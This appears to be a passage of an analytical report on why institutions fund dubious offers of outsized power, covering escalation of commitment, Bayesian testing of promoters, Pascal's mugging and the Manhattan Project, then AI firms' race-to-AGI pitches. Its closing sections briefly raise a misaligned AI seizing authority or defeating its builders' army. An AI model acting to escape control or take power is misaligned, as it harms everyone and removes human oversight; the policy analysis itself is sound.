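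The effect of responsibility is therefore probably real but less dependable than textbooks suggest. A change in method may help explain the Polish study's result. Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it would confuse the comparison. A sponsor inside a ministry has usually written many such justifications and defended them to colleagues. If writing them is what commits people, the Polish study removed the part of the experiment that most resembles a sponsor's position.

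Some evidence also comes from real organisations. *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (Camerer and Weber, 1998) re-examined a claim that American basketball teams give too much playing time to players they drafted early. After allowing for other explanations, it still found escalation, but less than the original study had. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested a remedy in a working organisation: having someone other than the original decision-maker decide whether to continue. This helped under some conditions.

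### How denial spreads through a group

A sponsor rarely works alone, but all of the sponsor's colleagues may ignore the bad news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, every member of a group learns that their shared project is in trouble. Members can accept the news and stop wasting effort on the project, but then they must live with a bleak outlook until the end. If they explain the news away, they stay hopeful for now and keep working on something that will probably fail.

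Whether officials face the truth about a failure or deny it depends on what their colleagues do. Suppose a worthless device will cost a ministry £10 million if everyone stops now, but £100 million if most people carry on. The truth is more painful for an official whose colleagues are in denial, because the loss will be much larger and the official cannot prevent it alone. That gives the official more reason to deny it too, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

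The model also shows how closely people's fortunes must be tied together for this to happen. Let *q* be the chance of success that everyone saw at the start. Let *H* be what the project is worth to each member if it is good, and *L* what it is worth if it is bad and everyone carries on, which is a negative number. Finally, let *d* be the share of each member's result that depends on other people's actions. Realism and denial can then each sustain themselves in the same group if

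(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *L*) < *d* × (−*L*)

and the members care about staying hopeful to a moderate degree. If they care very little they will all be realists, and if they care a great deal they will all be in denial.

Suppose the project looked 80 per cent likely to succeed, and was worth 10 to each member if it succeeded and −10 if it failed. The left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 10 × *d*, so the condition holds once more than 40 per cent of each person's result depends on the others. Two ministries could then receive the same bad news, and one could stop while the other carried on. If carrying on did colleagues no harm even in the bad case, *L* would not be negative and the condition could never hold. Bénabou regards such shared optimism as useful morale, as in a losing sports team.

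Publishing one bad test result can break an information cascade, but it may have no effect on a group in denial, because everyone in the group has already seen the result.

The model also predicts that beliefs will spread down a hierarchy. Workers have more reason to share their managers' denial than managers have to share theirs, because workers can lose their jobs if their managers are deluded, whereas a deluded worker does a manager much less harm. This is only a tendency. Colonel González, for example, who ran the Huemul project for Perón, lost faith in Richter while Perón was still backing him.

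Bénabou expects the problem to be worst in projects that involve new and complex technology, usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster, and are hard for the people involved to leave. A secret weapons programme can easily meet all three conditions. Its staff may not be able to tell another employer what they worked on.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Bénabou cites research showing that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, which suggests they did not privately expect a crash. But he acknowledges that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm. It is also hard to distinguish officials in denial from those who know the truth and keep quiet to protect their careers, because both behave the same way. An anonymous survey might reveal the doubts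 of officials who were keeping quiet, but those in denial would sincerely report that all was well.

People who would agree at the outset to protect dissenters may therefore turn against them when bad news arrives. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. This is a reason to set up protections for dissenters before a project begins, while its members still want to hear the truth.

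### Helping the victim accept the loss

Sooner or later the money runs out or a test exposes the device, and its backers have to admit, at least to themselves, that they were wrong. In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman studied how others help people through such moments. The title comes from the slang of American confidence tricksters, who call their victim the mark. They let the mark win a little, persuade them to stake much more, and then stage an "accident" in which the mark loses everything. One of the gang sometimes stays behind to console the mark, or "cool" them out, so that they don't go to the police.

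Goffman argues that victims are angry partly because the loss damages their view of themselves. By joining the scheme, the victim has claimed to be a shrewd judge of a deal, and the loss destroys that claim. The consoler must therefore offer the victim another self-image. A senior figure may break the news, or the victim may get a harmless new post with a better title. Stalling lets the victim keep thinking there is a slight chance that the loss has not really happened. The two sides may also silently agree that the victim will leave quietly and everyone will pretend it was the victim's own choice.

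Goffman's idea of consoling the victim fits a failed government programme well, although his essay contains no data and he distinguished confidence tricks on private people from frauds on organisations. The essay also applies the idea to dismissed employees, rejected suitors and angry customers. In an agency, the sponsor's own superiors often do the consoling, and they have their own reasons to keep the failure quiet. They can move the sponsor to another post, describe the programme as research that has run its course and classify the file. This spares everyone involved embarrassment, but it also keeps outsiders from learning that the device did not work.

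The Pentagon may have kept dealing with Dennis Montgomery because the CIA stayed silent. At Elf, the promoters promised partial repayment, which let the company and the promoters treat the affair as an unlucky investment for a little longer.

Sparing the sponsor embarrassment can also be useful. A sponsor who expects public disgrace will fight to keep the project alive, so a dignified exit may end it years earlier. The harm comes from hiding the failure as well. An agency could spare the sponsor and still write a full account for other agencies to read.

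### One more payment

A promoter who wants more money has to keep the institution from reaching that point, and can use a failure as a reason to continue. The simplest excuse, which Elf heard after drilling dry wells, is that the device needs refinement.

Another excuse is that the operator made a mistake. In the late 2000s Iraq bought large numbers of the ADE 651, a supposed bomb detector that was little more than an aerial on a plastic handle. When a New York Times reporter tried one in a Baghdad office in 2009, it failed to find weapons in plain view. The Iraqi general who had championed the device said the reporter needed more training. This excuse works particularly well because nobody can prove they were skilled enough to get a result.

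The promoter can also say that success is only one payment away. The standard advice to ignore sunk costs offers little protection against this. Suppose a working device would be worth £100 million, the promoter asks for a final £5 million, and the official puts the chance of success at 10 per cent. The payment looks worthwhile because its expected return is £10 million. The device still doesn't work, and the promoter asks for another final £5 million. An official who ignores past spending and still puts the chance at 10 per cent will pay again. After 20 such payments, the institution has spent £100 million, the full value of a working device, even though each payment looked worthwhile.

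The earlier payments are gone and should not count as a reason to continue. The official's mistake is to also ignore what they show about the reliability of the promoter's forecasts. After several failures, the estimated chance of success should be far below 10 per cent.

Promoters can create sunk costs on purpose, even when what they are selling works. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licence, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A promoter who asks for a modest first payment, a laboratory or a public announcement may also be trying to create sunk costs, although an honest inventor may need the same things to begin.

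### When it makes sense to continue

Hard projects often fail early, so an institution that stopped at the first failure would rarely build anything difficult. In 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret programme to photograph the Soviet Union from space and return the film in a capsule. About a dozen missions failed in a row, and cancelling the programme after the tenth would have looked prudent. But in August 1960 a capsule came back with film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights by U-2 spy planes combined.

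An institution should continue a project if the benefits still to come outweigh the costs still to come. If a £100 million project needs £10 million more and will then be worth £30 million, the institution should finish it, even though it should never have started. To outsiders, finishing it looks the same as escalation.

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational to let past spending influence a decision, for three kinds of reason. Past spending can provide information, for example if each failed attempt has ruled out one cause of the trouble. It can affect reputation, since a government that abandons projects easily may struggle to find contractors for the next one. It can also leave too little money or time to start on an alternative.

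A sponsor who stops a project reveals that approving it was a mistake, while one who continues may protect their reputation for several more years. Continuing can therefore be rational for the sponsor even when it ruins the institution. Training sponsors to reason better would not help in that case, because their reasoning is already sound.

Keeping a project alive can also make financial sense. O'Brien and Folta (2009) point out that a firm that stays in an industry keeps the chance to profit if conditions improve, so it should not necessarily leave as soon as its expected returns fall below zero. *Mnemonomics*, an economics paper, suggests that past spending can also be a reason to continue, because people who cannot remember all their reasons for starting a project can infer from a large investment that those reasons were good. In its experiment, people became more eager to finish expensive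 projects when the researchers limited what they could remember. Relying on past spending in this way is sensible for someone who once examined the project carefully, but it would mislead an official who inherits a project that nobody examined, such as the sniffer planes.

### What would tell the two apart

Even at the time, an outsider could have seen how Corona's failures differed from Elf's. Corona's engineers could usually find out what had gone wrong, and the faults changed as they fixed them. Early film tore in the vacuum of space, so they switched to a tougher material. In April 1960 the camera ran through its whole supply of film for the first time, although that capsule was then lost. When Elf's wells turned out to be dry, only the promoters could explain why.

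But a clever promoter can describe a different fault each time. A better sign is a prediction that the promoter commits to in advance and that could turn out to be wrong. We can calculate the value of such a prediction. Suppose an official initially thinks a device is equally likely to be real or worthless, and suppose a worthless device always fails.

If the promoter says that even a real device will fail nine times in ten at this stage, each failure is almost as likely with a real device as with a worthless one. After ten failures the odds that it is real have fallen only to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 to 1, which is still a 26 per cent chance. If the promoter had instead committed to success in half of all trials, ten failures would cut the odds to 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The institution has seen the same ten failures in both cases. It learns far more in the second because the promoter said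 beforehand what a working device would do. (The calculation treats the trials as independent, so one fault that spoiled all ten would make them count for less.)

An excuse should count only if it was given before the test. A promoter who says beforehand that the device does not work in the rain has made a claim that someone can check, but one who says so only after it has failed in the rain is explaining away the result. A promoter's prediction should therefore state what will happen, by what date and under what conditions, and someone other than the promoter or sponsor should judge whether it came true.

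Honest inventors sometimes miss such a target, as Corona's engineers repeatedly did, so a single miss should not always end a project. It should lower the official's estimate of the chance that the device will work, by an amount the two sides could have roughly agreed on beforehand. An inventor in the earliest stage of research may be unable to promise any result, but can still say what they would expect to see if the idea were wrong. If no result would count against the device, the institution will learn nothing from the next failure.

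## Can it be rational to accept a long shot at decisive advantage?

An official can believe that a device almost certainly doesn't work and still have a good argument for buying it. If a working device would be worth £1 billion and this one has a 1 in 100 chance of working, its expected value (the prize multiplied by its probability) is £10 million, so any lower price looks like a bargain. People reason in a similar way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

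The argument is stronger when a rival might get the device, because refusing then risks what the institution already has. In early 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked his colleague Enrico Fermi how likely it was that splitting uranium atoms would set off a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Fermi called it a remote possibility, about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

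### The letter to Roosevelt

Rabi was asking on behalf of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who lived in a New York hotel and had no university post. Later that year Szilard made the American government an offer of outsized power that turned out to be sound, although it looked much like the ones that failed. He promised bombs far more powerful than any in existence, warned about a rival (Germany), and wanted secrecy.

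It also had a famous endorser. Einstein (1939) wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* that work by Fermi and Szilard, which he had seen in manuscript, led him to expect that uranium could become an important new source of energy. He had done no tests himself, and had first heard of a possible chain reaction when Szilard visited him that July. Alexander Sachs, an economic adviser to an investment company, took the letter to Roosevelt, bypassing the government departments.

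Unlike Elf's promoters, Szilard had made a claim that other people could check without him. A chain reaction requires each splitting atom to release neutrons that can split others. Szilard described the first test in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's team found them with a completely different experiment, and a French team under Frédéric Joliot published the same result that month.

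Much remained uncertain, and even these physicists made mistakes. Fermi and Szilard believed for a time that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until George Placzek showed them they were wrong. Szilard then turned to graphite. In a memorandum to the government, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) wrote that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether a large experiment would succeed.

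*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (Roosevelt, 1939) announced a board to "thoroughly investigate" the idea. At its first meeting, on 21 October, Szilard said he needed about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that would follow. The army's representative, Colonel Adamson, objected that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. When the physicist Eugene Wigner replied that in that case perhaps someone should cut the army's budget, Adamson told him he could have the $2,000.

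The government then increased the money in steps, which *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history, sets out in detail.

| Date | Commitment | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 for materials | Several teams had detected the neutrons |
| November 1940 | $40,000 contract with Columbia University | Graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had thought |
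| July 1941 | $267,000 | A first review by the National Academy of Sciences |
| December 1941 | Decision to enlarge the programme | Two more Academy reviews and a separate British one |

By November 1941, more than two years after Einstein signed the letter, the approved projects came to only about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. The Academy's reviewers did not see the British report, so the government had two independent opinions before it committed to a large programme. The proposed budget for 1943 was far larger. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014), the Army's share alone was $54 million.

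Some of this slowness was indifference rather than prudence. Szilard complained that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Five days before the October meeting, he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, which he could have returned undamaged. Its director of research said he was a gambling man but wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The company later offered only to sell the graphite. A test that cheap was worth running at once, even at long odds, and the lost months could have been disastrous if Germany had been as far ahead as Szilard feared.

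### One real offer in a thousand

An official in 1939 could not have known that Szilard's offer, out of many strange proposals, would become famous. Suppose that one offer in 1,000 is real, which matches the share of valuable ideas that Scott recorded for the US Army in the First World War.

A ministry asks each promoter for a demonstration. A real device passes 90 per cent of the time. A worthless one passes 20 per cent of the time, because the promoter runs the demonstration and can use tricks or choose favourable conditions. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that a device which passes is real:

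(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.45 per cent

Of 10,000 offers, 10 are real and 9 of those pass. The other 9,990 are worthless, but 1,998 of them also pass, so only 9 of the 2,007 devices that pass are real. An official who has just watched a device work may feel 90 per cent sure that it is real if they confuse the chance that a real device passes with the chance that a device that passes is real.

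Now suppose the ministry uses a blind test, in which neither the promoter nor the operator knows the right answer, and only 0.1 per cent of worthless devices pass. Nine real devices and about 10 worthless ones pass, so a device that passes has a 47 per cent chance of being real. Real devices do equally well in both tests, so a pass in the blind test is about a hundred times more convincing only because worthless devices hardly ever pass it.

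### Why the weak demonstration seems to be enough

Suppose a real device is worth a million units and the price is 1,000. Before any test, the expected value is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so the ministry would just break even on average. After the promoter's demonstration, the expected value rises to about 4,484, for an apparent expected profit of 3,484. The ministry therefore seems to have a good reason to buy, even though the device is still more than 99 per cent likely to be worthless.

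The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only buying and refusing. The ministry could also run the blind test first and buy only if the device passes. It would avoid paying for nearly all the worthless devices, which saves about 995 units on average. It would also reject one real device in ten, for an average loss of about 448 units. Testing first is therefore worth about 547 units more than buying immediately, so the ministry should be willing to pay up to that amount for the test, which is more than half the price of the device.

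| Policy for 10,000 offers | Devices bought | Real devices among them | Net result before the cost of blind tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Buy after the promoter's demonstration | 2,007 | 9 | +6,993,000 |
| Buy after the demonstration and then a blind test | about 10 | about 8 | +8,090,000 |
| Buy after a blind test alone | about 19 | 9 | +8,981,000 |

These figures assume that a trick that works in the demonstration doesn't help in the blind test. The ministry should skip the demonstration and blind-test every device unless each test costs more than about 111 units. Above that, it does better to let the promoter's demonstration weed out some of the worthless devices first.

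The better test also protects the ministry if its estimate of the base rate is wrong. If only one offer in 10,000 is real, a device that passes the promoter's demonstration has an expected value of about 450, so buying it for 1,000 is a mistake. A device that passes the blind test still has an 8 per cent chance of being real and an expected value of more than 82,000. Since nobody knows the true base rate for such offers, a decision that is still right when the estimate is off by a factor of ten is much safer.

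Testing first can be the wrong choice if it takes too long. In this example, even if the test is free, buying immediately is better once the ministry thinks the chance of losing the offer during the test is above about 14 per cent. A promoter therefore gains a lot by inventing a deadline, so the ministry should ask for evidence that the deadline is real as well as evidence that the device works.

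Officials who see hundreds of worthless offers can also make the opposite mistake and stop looking. Scott observed that everyone who examined inventions from the public soon became negative. He suggested that some staff should only grade ideas, so that the people who studied the best ones would still hope to find something. The board itself asked inventors for a working model, which took little effort and still gave a real invention a chance. None of the perpetual-motion inventors produced one. One had a flywheel that stopped about five degrees short of a full turn, and he wanted help getting it the rest of the way.

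Unlikely inventors were occasionally right. Time's *National Defense* recounts how one got in to see Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, during the First World War because a sentry was absent, and sold him an antenna device. The device contributed to the successful minefield in the North Sea.

### A promise that costs nothing to enlarge

The expected-value argument depends on the size of the prize, and the promoter often supplies that number. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger first offers to bring back double the money, then ten times the money. When Pascal concedes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

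The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet. He would have been vulnerable to the same trick with any tiny probability he named, because the mugger could always promise more.

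A promoter can do this to the ministry too, by raising the promised prize from one million units to ten million. If the ministry keeps its estimate at 0.45 per cent, it will pay up to about 45,000 units for the same device.

Pascal's first answer is a good defence. Suppose devices that deliver ten million units are ten times rarer than those that deliver one million, while frauds are equally likely to promise either amount. The larger promise is about a tenth as likely to be true, so the promoter gains nothing by exaggerating. But nobody has shown that credibility must always fall as fast as the promise grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, wrote that he had no satisfactory resolution.

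Another reply is to limit how much any prize can be worth. This works fairly well for military offers, because a government that can already overpower every rival gains little from becoming ten times stronger. It helps less if the buyer counts benefits to everyone who will ever live. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

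A third reply is that Pascal could also receive an enormous reward by some unlikely route if he keeps the wallet. If he takes one such possibility seriously, he should take them all seriously, and he has no particular reason to think paying this mugger makes a reward more likely. Similarly, a ministry that pays one promoter has less money for the next, whose offer may be real.

Not every long shot is a mugging. Insurers routinely deal with chances of 1 in 1,000, and Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was far higher than the one-in-quadrillions odds in Pascal's case. Physicists could also check Szilard's offer by measuring the energy and the neutrons themselves. A buyer should worry when only the promoter's word supports the size of the prize and no affordable test could change the estimate.

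### The best-looking of ten projects

Even without a dishonest promoter, a ministry can mislead itself in much the same way when it chooses among several projects. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a buyer who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose ten projects are all worth nothing, and the ministry's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of £100 million. On average, the best-looking project will appear to be worth £154 million. With three projects, the figure is £85 million. This can happen even if every expert did careful work, because the ministry picks the project whose value was most overestimated.

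*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this can happen even when the projects aren't worthless. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is actually best, and its true value is no higher. The ministry therefore overestimates its choice by at least as much as it overestimates the best project, and its error on the best project averages zero.

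The curse weakens only slowly as the best project's lead over the others grows. If three projects have true values £100 million apart, the ministry picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by £54 million on average. The original paper put this overestimate at the equivalent of £22 million because of a simulation error, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When the estimates share an error, such as the same wrong oil price, choosing among them adds less bias, but the shared error remains.

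Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and mix it with what the ministry expected beforehand. If the ministry expected such projects to be worth nothing on average, and both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is:

estimate × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is how much the true values of such projects vary, and *e* is the typical error. If both are £100 million, the winner's £154 million shrinks to £77 million. If *s* is only £20 million, the £154 million shrinks to about £6 million.

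When every estimate is equally uncertain, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged and only affects whether the top project still looks worth its cost. When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the project that the experts understand least has the largest errors, so it is the most likely to rank first by luck. In a list of otherwise ordinary projects, that project is often the one that offers outsized power.

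Ben-Haim asks where the ministry would get the figure for *s*. A company with many past results can estimate it from them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to experiments at Meta and reduced the exaggeration in the results that the company selected for launch. A ministry that considers one secret weapon a decade, and has classified its earlier failures, has no such record. It can still test the winning project again and rely on the new result alone, because there is no reason to expect the first test's lucky error to recur.

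### One buyer is enough

Several institutions can have this problem between them even if each considers only one offer. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. Suppose five institutions receive an offer that would harm everyone if any one of them accepted it. Each judges it separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving. The chance that at least one accepts is:

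1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

With ten institutions, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. Even if all of them are careful and want what is best for everyone, the most optimistic one decides for the rest. The mistake comes from acting alone, rather than from copying others as in an information cascade.

The curse matters most when the harm spreads. A company that buys a useless oil detector mainly hurts its owners, but a laboratory that gave a misaligned AI the authority it asked for could endanger everyone. The curse also helps promoters of ordinary worthless devices, because they need only one buyer. The sniffer-plane promoters had already received several refusals when Elf said yes.

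The chance is 41 per cent if the institutions' mistakes are unrelated. If all five relied on the same faulty report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would fall back to 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that the institutions share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of the five wrongly approve is less than 1 per cent. Institutions that cannot communicate can each demand more than a slightly favourable estimate. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, because there would again be a 41 per cent chance that at least one institution blocks a good offer by mistake.

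The main objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour their principle, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

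The objection is weaker for offers of outsized power, because an institution can usually test an offer without accepting it. Szilard and Zinn's afternoon experiment with the radium, for example, did not commit anyone to building a bomb. A government can test an offer right away even if it waits for others to agree before accepting it.

### If a rival might buy it

Waiting for others is hardest when one of them is an enemy. Suppose a device has passed the promoter's demonstration and has a 0.45 per cent chance of being real. A government that alone owns a working device gains a million units, and its rival loses a million. If both own one, neither has a lead. Each pays 1,000 to buy. The first government's expected results are:

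| | Rival buys | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys | −1,000 | +3,484 |
| Government refuses | −4,484 | 0 |

Buying is better by 3,484 whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both buy, both lose 1,000, and the promoter collects two payments. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if both refused, but neither can trust the other to refuse.

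The threat that "they will buy it if we do not" gives the government no extra reason to buy, because buying is worth the same whether or not the rival buys. The threat would matter if a rival's lead did more harm than the government's own lead did good, for example because the country might not survive. Even then, it would raise the stakes but would not make the device more likely to work, unless the rival has tested the device properly.

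If the device fails a blind test, the chance that it is real falls to about 0.045 per cent, and the expected loss from letting the rival have it is about 451 units. The government should then refuse to pay 1,000, even if it is certain that the rival will buy. If the rival's lead would cause a loss of ten million units instead of one million, the expected loss is about 4,500 and buying still seems justified, but a second test would be a better use of the money if there is time.

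Fear of a rival is therefore a reason to buy only if separate evidence suggests the device might work and owning one would reduce the danger. Owning a bomb may deter a rival who has one, but owning a codebreaking machine does not protect the buyer's secrets from a rival's machine. A promoter who talks about the rival instead of supplying evidence is only pressuring the buyer.

Competing buyers should also make a government more careful about the price. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence, which reports that classroom bidders paid an average of $10.01 for a jar worth $8.00. In such experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning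 bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

Roosevelt approved the uranium research because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. The fear was reasonable, since by April 1940 the Americans had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. But it was also exaggerated, because the German programme never came remotely close to a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had helped start the British project because of the German threat, later left the American one after concluding that he had overestimated the danger. The research Roosevelt approved cost only $6,000, so the government could afford to be wrong about Germany.

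## What have AI companies and advocates promised governments, and how sound are the promises?

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, sought billions of dollars from the American government. He warned intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI could not keep up without the money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes the story from the New Yorker, one official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

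Szilard had also warned of a rival in 1939, but he could point to neutrons that other laboratories had detected. China's government published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but this ambition for an industry did not show that a secret crash programme existed.

### Who offered what, and who gained

Transformer, a publication about AI, describes how companies later used the race with China to ask for contracts, export rules and lighter regulation. Transformer is not neutral, since its main funder, as the article discloses, is a foundation that worries about catastrophic risks from AI and that paid for policy fellows in Washington under President Joe Biden. But the promoters made most of these statements in public, so readers can check them.

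| Promoter | Promise or warning | What the promoter stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir | "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI" | Military contracts, which have reached up to $10 billion |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | More military work, after a $249 million deal in 2022 |
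| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | "the free world's very survival is at stake" | Returns for his fund, which manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" | Chip controls that also hold back Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |

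Anthropic wants the government to keep advanced chips from China, and Nvidia wants to sell them there, yet both present their policy as the way for America to win. An official who accepts that there is a race therefore still has very little guidance on what to do.

A promoter's profit doesn't show that a promise is false. Aschenbrenner started his fund shortly after publishing his forecast, which suggests that he believed it. He also profits if governments believe it, because they will then spend more on the things his fund owns.

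In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners were endorsing a forecast, since no AGI existed for them to examine, but a busy legislator could mistake their recommendation for a finding that the project would work.

Witnesses before Congress sometimes promised much less. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the AI race. Microsoft sells AI services worldwide and would gain from looser export rules. By the autumn of 2026, Congress was also hearing from critics of the race, including a member of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.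 Amodei called on the industry to slow down that month (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

"Winning" can therefore mean selling the most software, having a better-equipped army or gaining permanent power over every rival. Companies already sell AI products and armies already use them, so a promoter can easily present evidence of ordinary usefulness as if it supported the promise of permanent power.

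### The case that the lead would be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most careful argument that the advantage is real. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. Wang took out the "AI War" advertisement. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and see it as a way to speed up every future military invention at once.

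They distinguish two levels of advantage. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power and water systems would let its owner subdue rivals, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, for example by locating every nuclear submarine or reliably shooting down missiles.

The speed would come from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. Multiplying these gives the labour of a million researchers, but they assume progress would become only ten times faster. Even that would fit a decade of AI development into one year. A rival one year behind could then be, in effect, ten years behind.

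Such a lead would be decisive only if it opened too suddenly for rivals to follow and also defeated nuclear deterrence. Defeating deterrence would be very hard, partly because finding nuclear-armed submarines takes software and sensors in the sea, which would take time to build. If AI instead improves gradually and spreads through the economy, as electricity did, other countries can probably stay close enough to defend themselves.

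Transformer also questions whether China is in this race. China's main AI strategy focuses on using AI in industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and the government's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to it. A published plan also wouldn't reveal a secret project. The evidence shows that American promoters have overstated China's commitment to a race for AGI, but it doesn't rule out China joining one.

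### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the promise for the sake of argument and find that the case for racing requires two assumptions. One is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Without that understanding, China would have no reason to race.

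From these assumptions they derive a danger of war. Chinese leaders would see an American project close to success as a threat to their country's survival. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, might then seem safer to them than waiting. The United States could avoid this risk in only three ways, and each has a problem:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win.
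- The United States might hide the project, but its data centres and energy use would be hard to conceal, and the Soviet Union obtained secrets even from the original Manhattan Project.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI both more dangerous and more likely. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave developers very little time to adapt their safety methods. Katzke and Futerman say that racing raises the risk of losing control, but they do not say how likely it is.

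Even if the AI stayed under control, it could damage the democracy it was meant to protect. A few people in a company or security agency would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters as over China, which would make a coup much easier. The race would also reward speed and secrecy, so the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

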